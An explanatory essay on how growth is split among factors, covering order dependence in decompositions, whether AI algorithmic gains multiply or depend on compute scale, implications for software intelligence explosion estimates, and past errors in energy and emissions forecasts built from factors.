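Two hypothetical AI companies each start with 1 unit of effective compute. One quadruples its compute without changing its methods, and the other triples its efficiency without buying more chips. Their combined effective compute rises from 2 to 7, or 3.5×. If the compute change is counted first, it raises the total from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5. If it is counted last, it raises the total from 4 to 7, a factor of 1.75. Compute's log share is 73 per cent in the first case and 45 per cent in the second. The log share for a whole industry can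 therefore depend on the order of counting, whereas a single model has a unique log share.

Dietzenbacher and Los measured how much the choice of decomposition matters. They split the growth of labour costs in 214 Dutch industries between 1986 and 1992 into four factors: labour cost per unit of output, the inputs that industries need from one another, the mix of goods that final buyers want, and the level of final demand. Four factors can change in 24 orders, and each order accounts for all of the growth. Dietzenbacher and Los found no theoretical reason to prefer one order over another.

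In an average industry, the highest and lowest credit for a factor differed by 31 to 60 per cent of that factor's mean credit, depending on the factor. In Dutch bars and restaurants, for example, labour costs rose from 189 million to 416 million guilders. Under one order, the mix of demand got 53 per cent of the credit and its level got 26 per cent, so the mix looked about twice as important. Under another order, the mix got 37 per cent and the level got 44 per cent, so the level looked more important.

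Combining industries into larger groups reduced the spread only a little. The average of two orders, one the reverse of the other, was close to the average of all 24, but the two orders often spanned a much narrower range. Using values halfway between the first and last years also came close to the full average and left a very small remainder, but Dietzenbacher and Los objected that this "only conceals the problem". They recommended publishing the range alongside the average.

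De Boer later applied the logarithmic mean to the same data and got results very close to the average of all 24 orders. The agreement between two sensible averages is reassuring, but the results from the individual orders still differ just as much. Jensen, of Statistics Denmark, likewise found that choices made before an analysis begins can change its results and probably even its conclusions.

### Do improvements in AI multiply?

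In AI, unlike in the cases so far, the formula itself is often in doubt, because analysts have to find out whether improvements multiply at all.

An image classifier's accuracy, for example, is not a simple product, because it can't exceed 100 per cent and the benefit of more compute may depend on how much data the developer has. An analyst dividing up progress in accuracy therefore needs a rule for handling the order in which factors are credited. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values. They fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image classifiers and gave roughly 45 per cent of the credit to compute, 45 per cent to algorithms and 10 per cent to data. They also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, or about 2.5× a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time.

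Those shares describe image recognition before 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the paper's point about thresholds is still useful. Epoch AI explains that if analysts measure the compute needed to reach an easy level of accuracy, old models soon reach it with extra compute, and algorithms look less important. At a hard level, old models might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain almost everything. Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold depending on the level chosen.

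Forecasters usually assume that efficiency gains in language models multiply. If one new method halves the compute a developer needs and another cuts it to a third, the two together should cut it to a sixth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Switching to an older way of encoding word positions, for instance, multiplied the compute needed by 1.44, and switching to an older activation function (the formula that transforms signals inside the network) multiplied it by 1.17.

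They then reversed four changes at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern model would be 3.55× as efficient as the older one, but they measured only 1.33×. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a network that many language researchers used before the transformer. Multiplying predicted a gain of 21.7×, but they measured 7.9×.

These two pieces of evidence are not really independent. The predicted 21.7× is the 3.55× for the four later changes multiplied by about 6.1× for the step from the LSTM to the older transformer. Dividing the measured 7.9× by the 1.33× measured for the later changes gives almost the same figure for that step, about 5.9×, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the later changes.

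The size of the result is also uncertain. The main figures come from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual runs instead, the four changes were worth 2.7× and the whole move from the LSTM was worth 5.9×. Both are still below the predictions, so the direction of the result seems more certain than its size. The models were tiny, and the researchers compared them at a fairly high loss that even the worst version could reach.

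Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by imagining a modern car with a Model T engine. The engine might work worse there than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Someone who used this experiment to measure progress in engines would overestimate it, and testing an old component in a modern language model has the same problem.

This is order dependence again. Removing a component from a finished model measures its gain when added last, while adding it to the old model would measure its gain when added first. If order made no difference, the separate gains would multiply to the joint gain, and in this experiment they didn't. So even log shares for these components depend on the order. For the same reason, forecasters should be careful about multiplying gains from different papers. Ten improvements worth 1.3× each multiply to almost 14×, but a developer who adopts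 all ten may gain much less.

### Crossing model recipes with data

Patel and Han seem to have found the opposite. Their experiment, which gave gains of 12.0× from better data and 3.7× from better model recipes between 2019 and 2025, crossed seven recipes with seven datasets. They trained a model for each of the 49 pairings with about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and scored it on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Then they fitted a formula with no interaction term:

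score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

This explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores. The other 12 per cent includes both interactions and noise, which are hard to separate because each pairing had only one training run. Patel and Han concluded that gains from recipes and data are mostly independent, so a developer does not need a particular dataset to benefit from a particular recipe.

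Both results can hold, partly because the experiments combined different things. Gundlach and colleagues mixed old and new parts inside one model, where the parts have to work closely together. Patel and Han kept each recipe whole and changed the training text. A model's normalisation and position encoding may well depend on each other more than either depends on the training text.

The two results also use different units. Additive scores do not imply that compute gains multiply. Suppose that better data and a better recipe each add 5 points at every compute budget, with no interaction, and that the old method loses 5 points if its compute falls by a factor of 4 and another 5 if it then halves. Each improvement alone lets a developer match the old score with 4× less compute. Together they offset a 10-point drop, so the developer can match the old score with 8× less compute, not the 16× that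 multiplication would give.

Patel and Han's compute figures show a shortfall of this kind. Measured separately, recipes improved efficiency by 1.24× a year and data by 1.51×, which multiply to 1.87×. Measured together, they improved it by 1.57× a year. Over six years, the joint gain comes to about 15×, while the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× multiply to 44×. The results therefore agree with Gundlach and colleagues on the point that matters most for effective compute, that multiplying separate gains overstates the total.

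The gap is big enough to change how the credit is divided. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 data, data gets 92 per cent of the logarithmic gain when it is changed first and 52 per cent when it is changed last. Data gets the larger share either way, but "mostly data" fairly describes only the first result.

The 88 per cent figure does not rule out large interactions either. In the example at the start, the four possible totals are 1 with neither improvement, 4 with compute alone, 3 with efficiency alone, and 12 with both. A formula that only adds effects explains 87 per cent of the variance in these totals, even though the corner makes up 6 of the 11 units of growth. A good additive fit can miss a lot when a developer has all the improvements at once, which is the one case a forecaster cares about.

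Patel and Han qualify their result. They think model research was probably valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, and only secondarily because it saved compute. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become impossibly slow. Much of the work on model design has gone into removing these obstacles. Patel and Han compare this work to replacing a sailboat with a container ship, which may be no faster but can carry far more.

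Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ run, so most of these obstacles would not have come up. The value of data may also change with model size, since small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments also suggest that some gains grow with compute. So the 3.7× for recipes may be about right for a small model and far too low for a large one.

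## What if the gain from an algorithm depends on compute?

A single multiplier can't describe a gain that grows with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of compute. If the old method with C operations performs as well as the new method with C ÷ f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at C. Unless f is constant, "this method is worth 3×" is incomplete without the compute scale.

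In this definition C is the old method's compute. People usually know the compute of the run that used the new method, so the next example uses that. (A method worth 8× in a run of 10²⁵ operations has f = 8 at 8 × 10²⁵.)

Most published estimates assume that the gain is the same at every level of compute. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold gain per year comes from a model in which better methods raise the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute but don't change its slope. Epoch AI left changes in slope to later work, which would have to compare gains at very different compute budgets.

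Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute, measured relative to the old method, by 2 in a run of 10²² operations and by 8 in a run of 10²⁵. A developer who goes from the old method with 10²² operations to the new method with 10²⁵ increases effective compute from 10²² to 8 × 10²⁵, or 8,000-fold.

| Order of events | Growth on adopting the method | Growth from the scale-up | Method's log share |
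|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, then scale up | 2× | 4,000× | 8 per cent |
| Scale up, then adopt | 8× | 1,000× | 23 per cent |

A product of two independent factors has only one set of log shares, but here efficiency depends on compute. The method alone would have given a 2× gain and the extra compute alone 1,000×, which multiply to 2,000×. The remaining factor of 4 arose only because the developer had both.

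The usual way of calculating algorithmic efficiency hides this. An analyst who divides effective compute by actual compute at the end gets 8×, and so a share of 23 per cent, whichever order the developer followed. If the developer adopted the method at the start and discovered nothing afterwards, the analyst will still see efficiency rise from 2× to 8× and may mistake this for a stream of new ideas.

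### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

Something like this may have happened with language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, transformers resembling the 2017 original, and modern transformers, each at a range of sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. For each design they fitted a curve to the best loss available at each level of compute:

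L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of scaling removes. The estimated exponent α is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the older one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Despite the small differences in α, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times more compute for a modern transformer and about 31,000 times more for an LSTM.

The fitted curves imply that the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, because 1 − 0.067/0.093 is 0.28. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the gain. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, the measured gain was about 6× at the loss the transformer reached with 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at the loss it reached with 3 × 10¹⁶. The four changes that separate the modern transformer from the older one hardly affected the slope.

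Gundlach and colleagues found a second scale-dependent improvement by calculation. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended that developers with more compute spend most of it on a larger model, with parameters growing as compute^0.73. Two years later the Google DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla found that parameters and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the DeepMind scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute the older advice would have wasted. Their formula gives a gain from the newer advice of about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ operations, 1.2× at 10²⁰, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 46× at 10²⁵. Because the gain shrinks before it grows, an experiment at 10²⁰ operations would have shown little benefit from the change.

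They then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend value for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale they estimate a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. Switching to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and balancing parameters and data better contributes a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a log scale. Everything else they considered contributes a factor of about 2.6.

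If that is right, the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for roughly the same period did not require a steady supply of inventions. Measured efficiency would have kept rising if developers had made two important changes and then just bought more compute every year.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the difference this makes with figures from the first version of the paper. Efficiency grew 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but it would have grown only 155× if every run had used 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the 155× comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers could do only once, so efficiency would grow much more slowly in a later period with fixed compute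 and no comparable invention. The doubling time would also be different if compute were fixed at another scale.

### One set of models, two growth rates

Gundlach and colleagues draw a stranger conclusion about measurement by considering a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which pass each token through only some of their parameters. The compute increases every year while the methods stay the same.

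The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, because each run uses more compute than the last and their advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The same models, with the same losses, show no efficiency growth relative to an ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, because their advantage over it stays at 2×.

If compute grows 4.2× a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for leading models, algorithms are credited with 25 per cent of the yearly log growth in effective compute when measured against the LSTM and none when measured against the dense transformer. Both figures are correct. But a forecaster who learns only that efficiency has been growing by 63 per cent a year could easily conclude that it would keep growing if compute stopped growing, whereas in this example it would stop at once. Gundlach and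 colleagues point out that even certainty about future growth relative to an old algorithm does not guarantee progress relative to current models.

The example assumes that mixture-of-experts gives the same 2× gain at every scale, which Forethought doubts. It cites one study that estimates the gain over dense models at 7× for 10²² operations and another that estimates it at 20× for 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain increases with compute. In that case, efficiency would grow when measured against a dense transformer too, and would stay constant only against a baseline that already used mixture-of-experts. The general point still holds, and the result depends even more on the baseline.

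Updating the baseline regularly would remove most of the problem. If analysts compared each year's methods with the previous year's, they would measure a gain when the developer in this example adopted mixture-of-experts and none afterwards.

### How far can the curves be extended?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts that scale dependence partly explains fast efficiency growth but is wary of relying on one paper. The experiments in its first version went up to about 10¹⁸ operations, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Its conclusions extended to 10²³, and nobody knows whether the lines stay straight that far.

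Small errors in the slopes can change the total a lot. Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the 3,360× total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let the curves move at 10¹⁶ as well, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million. The narrower range is more informative, since the wider one includes curves that miss the measured losses. In all these variants the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress, so the claim that a few such changes dominate is much safer than any particular total. The total also fell from 6,930× to 3,360× between versions of the paper.

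The statistical uncertainty in the fitted exponents is tiny, at most 0.001, but that assumes the researchers trained each design as well as possible. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas thousands of people have spent years tuning transformers. Better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve. Something similar happened with optimisers, the rules for adjusting parameters during training. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimiser, was inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that left only a small gap.

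The experiments also used a single source of training text, so they can't show whether better data changes the slope. The gain from better data might shrink as compute grows. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering out poor text helped small runs but harmed very large ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

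For forecasting in 2026, the biggest omission is probably post-training. Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining loss, and their main comparison ends in 2023, before developers began training models at length to reason. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because developers can only reward successes, and small models often produce none. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have achieved little. But nobody has published a curve for these gains like the one for LSTMs and transformers, and Forethought calls the question "deeply uncertain".

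There is also some evidence that scale dependence is not the main cause of recent efficiency gains. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Anthropic's later disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations fits the same pattern. If efficiency had been rising mainly because old inventions were being used at larger scales, its growth should have slowed when compute growth did. Better data seems a more likely explanation for the recent gains.

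### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classify individual algorithmic advances by how their gains vary with compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but does little at low compute, or even makes the model worse there.

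They use published results to classify the transformer (a gain of 20× to 50×), mixture-of-experts (7× to 11×) and sparse attention (4.8× to 7×) as compute-dependent. In sparse attention, the model relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. Their compute-independent group includes rotary position encoding, a way of representing word order, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size. Each gives a gain of about 1.7×.

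*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) says that compute-dependent advances have supplied perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. That figure probably compares the multipliers directly. Multiplying together the gains in the list from Josephson's team and converting them to log shares gives the compute-dependent group between 86 and 89 per cent. This is very close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88 per cent, but the transformer dominates both calculations, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

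The team also ran small tests, adding methods one at a time to a language model based on GPT-2. They used versions with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and trained each model for 50,000 steps. They measured each method's gain as the number of steps the plain model took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the altered model took.

| Method | Classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
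|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

(FlashAttention is faster code for the same calculation, so it saves time without reducing the number of operations.)

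Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their classification, since the compute-dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral. But the supposedly independent gains shrank when the model only doubled in size. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding each lost about a quarter of their gain, and the combined gain fell by almost half, so these gains also depend strongly on compute, but they fall as it rises. The last two rows also have a problem, because both methods reached a lower loss than the plain model in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The correct figure for sparse attention might be well above 1, which would support the classification. Multi-query attention is a poor test anyway, because its purpose is to make a finished model run faster. In the original experiments, it sped up one part of running the model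 twelvefold and made almost no difference to training speed.

Josephson also argues that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances, and that this makes a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve. That does not follow from the size of the gains, because a method whose benefit grows predictably with scale may be worth far more at large scale and still be easy to find at small scale. The larger of the two original transformers took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, less than a millionth of a modern frontier run, and its advantage was already obvious.

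Researchers can also measure a method's gain at several small scales and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson made a similar argument, and added that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though the world could do fewer runs at the growing frontier scale. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent methods. Measuring how a gain varies with scale can't resolve this disagreement about how much compute experiments need.

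### Measuring new methods at the old scale

Davidson returned to the subject in November 2026 to ask, more narrowly, how much scale dependence inflates the case for a software intelligence explosion. In many models the explosion happens if r, the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research inputs, is greater than 1. The evidence for r comes from years when training compute was growing quickly. During an explosion, compute would be nearly fixed, so any efficiency gains from using existing methods at larger scale would disappear.

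All the numbers in his argument are illustrative. In one example, mixture-of-experts gives a 1.1× gain in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a 4× gain in a run of 10²⁵. If developers discover it while their runs are small and an analyst measures it only after the scale-up, the analyst will credit research with the 4× gain, even though research without the scale-up would have produced far less.

Davidson thinks AI companies make a much smaller mistake, because they probably compare each model with recent methods. In his example, a company raises its training compute from 10²⁵ operations in 2025 to 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026 and records a gain of 3.3× over its 2025 methods. To remove the effect of the scale-up, he proposes that the company also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant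 compute is 2.5×.

Measuring more often shrinks the overstatement, which is why Davidson expects it to be small if companies measure progress every few months. In logarithms, the overstatement is roughly proportional to the change in methods between measurements multiplied by the growth in compute. Over a quarter of a year, each of these is about a quarter as large, so the overstatement is about a sixteenth as large. Four quarters add up to about a quarter of the annual overstatement. With Davidson's numbers, a 33 per cent overstatement of the year's gain falls to about 7 per cent.

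This reasoning seems sound, but Davidson is guessing about what companies do, and he asks them to publish the measurements that would show whether he is right. The reasoning also doesn't apply to most public estimates, which outsiders make by comparing models released years apart.

The remaining bias matters more the closer r is to 1. Suppose a company calculates r = 1.2 from the 3.3× gain. If the gain were 2.5× with the same research inputs, r would be 0.91, and the model would predict that progress fizzles out. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, suggests that the outcome may be that finely balanced. In simulations based on recent AI progress, an explosion occurred 49 per cent of the time, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

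Davidson's test also takes the 2026 methods as given. It measures how well they work at the 2025 scale, but researchers might not have found the same methods if compute had stayed at that scale. Forethought thinks researchers might have found fewer, because a scale-dependent method is easier to notice in larger runs. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

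*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling set by training compute, so freezing compute eventually stops progress. But it also suggests that developers may have produced algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to keep scaling up. Under a lasting limit on compute, they, or an AI system doing the research, might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past data on frontier developers cannot show how well that would work, because compute was growing throughout the period the data cover.

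## What went wrong when energy and emissions were forecast from factors?

Energy and emissions analysts have projected growth from factors for much longer than AI forecasters have, and other researchers have since checked their forecasts. Some forecasts got the total right but were badly wrong about its parts. Others assumed that a past improvement would continue, or that incomes would grow faster than they did.

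### Building a scenario from growth rates

The product in the Kaya identity becomes a sum when analysts write it in growth rates. If r is the continuous growth rate (the yearly change in the logarithm), then

r(emissions) = r(population) + r(income per person) + r(energy intensity) + r(carbon intensity)

Energy intensity is energy per unit of income, and carbon intensity is emissions per unit of energy. Raupach, Marland and colleagues (2007) point out in *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* that this sum is exact, not an approximation for small changes.

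The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that reviews climate research, reports how fast each factor changed worldwide from 1970 to 2004. Population grew 1.6 per cent a year and income per person 1.8 per cent, while energy intensity fell 1.2 per cent and carbon intensity 0.2 per cent. These rates add up to 2.0 per cent, and emissions grew 1.9 per cent a year. The difference is probably due to rounding.

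To build a scenario, an analyst chooses a future growth rate for each factor and adds the rates. Say population grows 0.8 per cent a year, income per person grows 2.0 per cent, energy intensity falls 1.5 per cent and carbon intensity falls 0.3 per cent. Emissions then grow 1 per cent a year, or 65 per cent over fifty years. If energy intensity instead falls 0.5 per cent a year, a difference of one percentage point that few readers would notice, emissions grow 172 per cent over the same period.

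Most published scenarios come from detailed models of the economy and the energy system rather than from four rates chosen directly. But anyone can calculate the four rates from a model's output, and most of the studies below found the errors that way.

### Accurate totals with inaccurate parts

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has projected national energy use in its *Annual Energy Outlook* since 1982. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) compared the first twenty years of these projections with what happened. Projections up to nine years ahead missed total energy use by about 2 per cent on average, and those 10 to 13 years ahead missed by 3 to 4 per cent.

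That apparently excellent record reflects errors that offset each other. Total energy use is national income (GDP) multiplied by energy intensity, and O'Neill and Desai also scored those two factors separately. At horizons of ten years or more, the GDP projections were typically over 15 per cent too high and the intensity projections over 15 per cent too low. Errors of 15 per cent in opposite directions give a total of 1.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.98 times the true value, which is only about 2 per cent too low.

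Some opposite errors in GDP and energy intensity are one error counted twice. EIA's estimates of GDP in the starting year were consistently too low, while its estimates of energy use were about right, so dividing energy use by GDP gave an intensity that was too high by about the same proportion. O'Neill and Desai argue that the long-run errors are different, because EIA's model uses GDP to project energy use. If GDP is too high, projected energy use should be too high as well, unless something else in the model is wrong. They could not tell from the split whether the model made energy use respond too weakly to income, assumed energy prices that were too high, or expected too much from efficiency.

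They warn that improving only the GDP projections would make the energy projections worse. In the example above, correcting GDP and leaving intensity alone increases the error from 2 per cent to 15 per cent. The increase might be smaller in practice, because intensity partly depends on GDP. If an extra 1 per cent of GDP raises energy use by 0.5 per cent in the model, correcting GDP lowers projected energy use by about 7 per cent, and the total ends up 9 per cent too low. A forecaster would have to rerun the model to find this out, because replacing only the GDP figure in the product leaves intensity unchanged.

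Errors in the parts of a sum can also cancel. Winebrake and Sakva (2006), in *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts*, examined five-year projections made between 1982 and 1998 and found a mean error of 0.1 per cent for total energy use. The projections for industry were 5.9 per cent too high on average, and those for transport were 4.5 per cent too low. The 0.1 per cent also understates the typical error in the total, because years that were too high offset years that were too low. O'Neill and Desai, who measured the size of errors regardless of direction, found a typical miss of about 2 per cent at similar horizons.

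### The covariance term

Statisticians have a formula for how errors in factors combine. Let ε be the error in the logarithm of each projection. Logarithms add, so the error in energy use is the error in GDP plus the error in intensity (and splitting it requires none of the Shapley or Divisia rules that analysts use for changes in ordinary units). The variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, is then

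Var(ε_energy) = Var(ε_GDP) + Var(ε_intensity) + 2 Cov(ε_GDP, ε_intensity)

With more factors, the total variance is the sum of every factor's variance plus twice the covariance of every pair. The covariance is negative when the two errors tend to have opposite signs and positive when they tend to have the same sign. It equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, which are the square roots of the variances.

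If each factor's error has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the error in the product depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the product's error |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 4.5 per cent |
| 0 | 14 per cent |
| +0.9 | 19.5 per cent |

A forecaster who gives each factor its own range and treats the ranges as independent has assumed the middle row, often without meaning to.

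EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers editions since 1994, has enough detail for a rough estimate of the real correlation. Ten years out, errors in GDP growth had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point a year, which builds up to about 10 per cent of GDP. The figure was 9.3 per cent for energy intensity and 8.0 per cent for total energy use. Treating these percentages as logarithms,

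0.080² ≈ 0.100² + 0.093² + 2 Cov

so the covariance is about −0.006 and the correlation about −0.66. If the errors had been independent, the standard deviation for energy use would have been nearly 14 per cent.

### When the errors stopped cancelling

A standard deviation measures how much errors vary around their average, so it can miss a bias that affects nearly every projection. In the same review, EIA reports that its projections of energy intensity were too high 96 per cent of the time. O'Neill and Desai had found that the long-range projections from earlier editions tended to be too low.

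The effect of this error on the total depended on the GDP forecast. Editions from the 1990s mostly projected too little economic growth, which partly offset their overestimates of intensity. The 1996 edition, for example, projected growth of about 2.5 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, but the economy grew 4.0 per cent a year. From the 2001 edition onwards, most projections of GDP growth were also too high, so the errors compounded. The 2007 edition projected 2.95 per cent a year through 2021, but growth averaged 1.67 per cent, so its projected economy for 2021 was about 22 per cent too large.

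EIA's projections of total energy use since 1994 have been too high 81 per cent of the time and have missed by 9.2 per cent on average. This average includes some very long horizons, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2 to 4 per cent that O'Neill and Desai found. Still, they had warned that the errors might not keep cancelling out. They quote Hans Landsberg, who reviewed a projection he had worked on in 1963, found that its accurate totals almost always came from large offsetting errors, and wrote that you can't "bank on" such errors.

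Part of the bias arises because EIA's main projection assumes that current laws stay the same, and new laws have generally reduced energy intensity. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the overestimates to later efficiency rules, slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, and a shift towards less energy-intensive business. Actual energy use has been roughly flat since the mid-2000s. New laws alone don't make a current-law projection wrong, but anyone who used it as a forecast would have expected too much energy use.

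Persistent errors also grow faster than random ones. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* looked at 14 combinations of fuel and consumer and found that errors often kept the same direction over time, at up to 7 per cent a year. If a growth rate is 1 percentage point too high every year, the projection is about 28 per cent too high after 25 years. If the yearly errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 point, the typical error after 25 years is about 5 per cent.

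### Assuming that improvement will continue

Forecasts of emissions depend on how quickly technology would improve without any climate policy. Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008), in *Dangerous assumptions*, argued that the IPCC's reference scenarios assumed a great deal of such improvement. They calculated what emissions would be through 2100 if the world kept using 1990 technology, then compared this "frozen technology" baseline with the IPCC's scenarios and with a path that would hold carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million.

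In the median scenario, following that path required cuts of 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon relative to frozen technology. The scenario assumed that 77 per cent of these cuts would happen automatically, without climate policy, leaving 23 per cent for policy. The automatic share ranged from 57 to 96 per cent across the other scenarios and averages they examined. If only half of the median scenario's automatic cuts happened, policy would have to deliver about 2.7 times as much as the scenario implied.

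The 77 per cent measures how much depends on an assumption that policymakers may not notice, because they usually look only at the cuts still needed after the reference scenario. It is not itself a forecasting error, since nobody expects technology to freeze. Whether the assumption is wrong depends on how technology actually changes.

In the early 2000s, the assumption that energy intensity and carbon intensity would keep falling seemed to be wrong. Raupach and colleagues applied the Kaya identity to nine regions covering the world and found that emissions growth had jumped from about 1.1 per cent a year in the 1990s to 3.2 per cent a year in 2000–2004. Population and income kept growing at about their earlier rates, but energy intensity and carbon intensity stopped falling, and both had risen slightly since 2002. Emissions were growing faster than in the most fossil-fuel-intensive of the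 IPCC's scenarios from the late 1990s. Pielke, Wigley and Green cite an estimate that China's emissions were growing 11 to 13 per cent a year, compared with 2.6 to 4.8 per cent for Asia in the scenarios.

The size of the stall depends on how analysts add up the incomes of different countries. Raupach and colleagues found that world energy intensity had stopped falling when they used market exchange rates. When they used purchasing power, which gives poorer countries more weight, they found a similar change in the trend, but the long-term decline was faster. The choice doesn't affect emissions, because it raises growth in one factor by exactly as much as it lowers growth in another.

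Five years is also a short test for scenarios that run to 2100. In *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios*, Manning, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) replied that recent emissions were within the range of the scenarios, and that the economic downturn seemed to have brought them back towards the middle. They added that the scenarios were meant to show long-term trends, not short-term fluctuations. This is a fair answer to the claim that the scenarios had already failed, but it does not show that the assumed improvement was safe to rely on for a century.

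### Assuming too much economic growth

Later scenarios had the opposite problem. In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) tested the sets of scenarios that the IPCC used for its fifth and sixth assessments. For each Kaya factor, they subtracted the observed growth rate for 2005–2017 from the projected rate for 2005–2020. Emissions had grown more slowly than projected in 83 per cent of the scenarios from the fifth assessment and 73 per cent of those from the sixth.

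The main reason was that every scenario in the newer set projected too much growth in income per person in every region. Population projections were quite accurate, and projected carbon intensity was slightly too high in most regions. World energy intensity followed the projections closely, so the stall of the early 2000s seems to have been temporary. But regional errors also cancelled in the world figure. Most scenarios had energy intensity too high in rich countries and too low in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. In the poorer regions this may be partly because projected income, the denominator of energy intensity, was too high.

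The financial crisis explains only some of the income error. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 almost eliminates the error for rich countries, but incomes in developing regions grew 1 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly than projected, mostly because of other years. Burgess and colleagues mention the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis. Forecasters could not have predicted those particular events, but they can expect similar ones. If a recession cuts income by 5 per cent once a decade, forecasters who use the growth rate of a normal year will overestimate growth by about half a percentage point a year.

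A forecaster who later gets the growth rate right will still have the level wrong. Burgess and colleagues calculate how fast income would have to grow between 2020 and 2040 to catch up with a scenario after a yearly error of E during the previous 15 years:

catch-up rate = projected rate + (15 ÷ 20) × E

Suppose a scenario projected income growth of 4 per cent a year up to 2020 and 3 per cent a year afterwards. If incomes grew only 2 per cent a year up to 2020, they would have to grow 4.5 per cent a year for the next 20 years to match the scenario by 2040. Burgess and colleagues think incomes are unlikely to catch up by 2040, but might by 2100.

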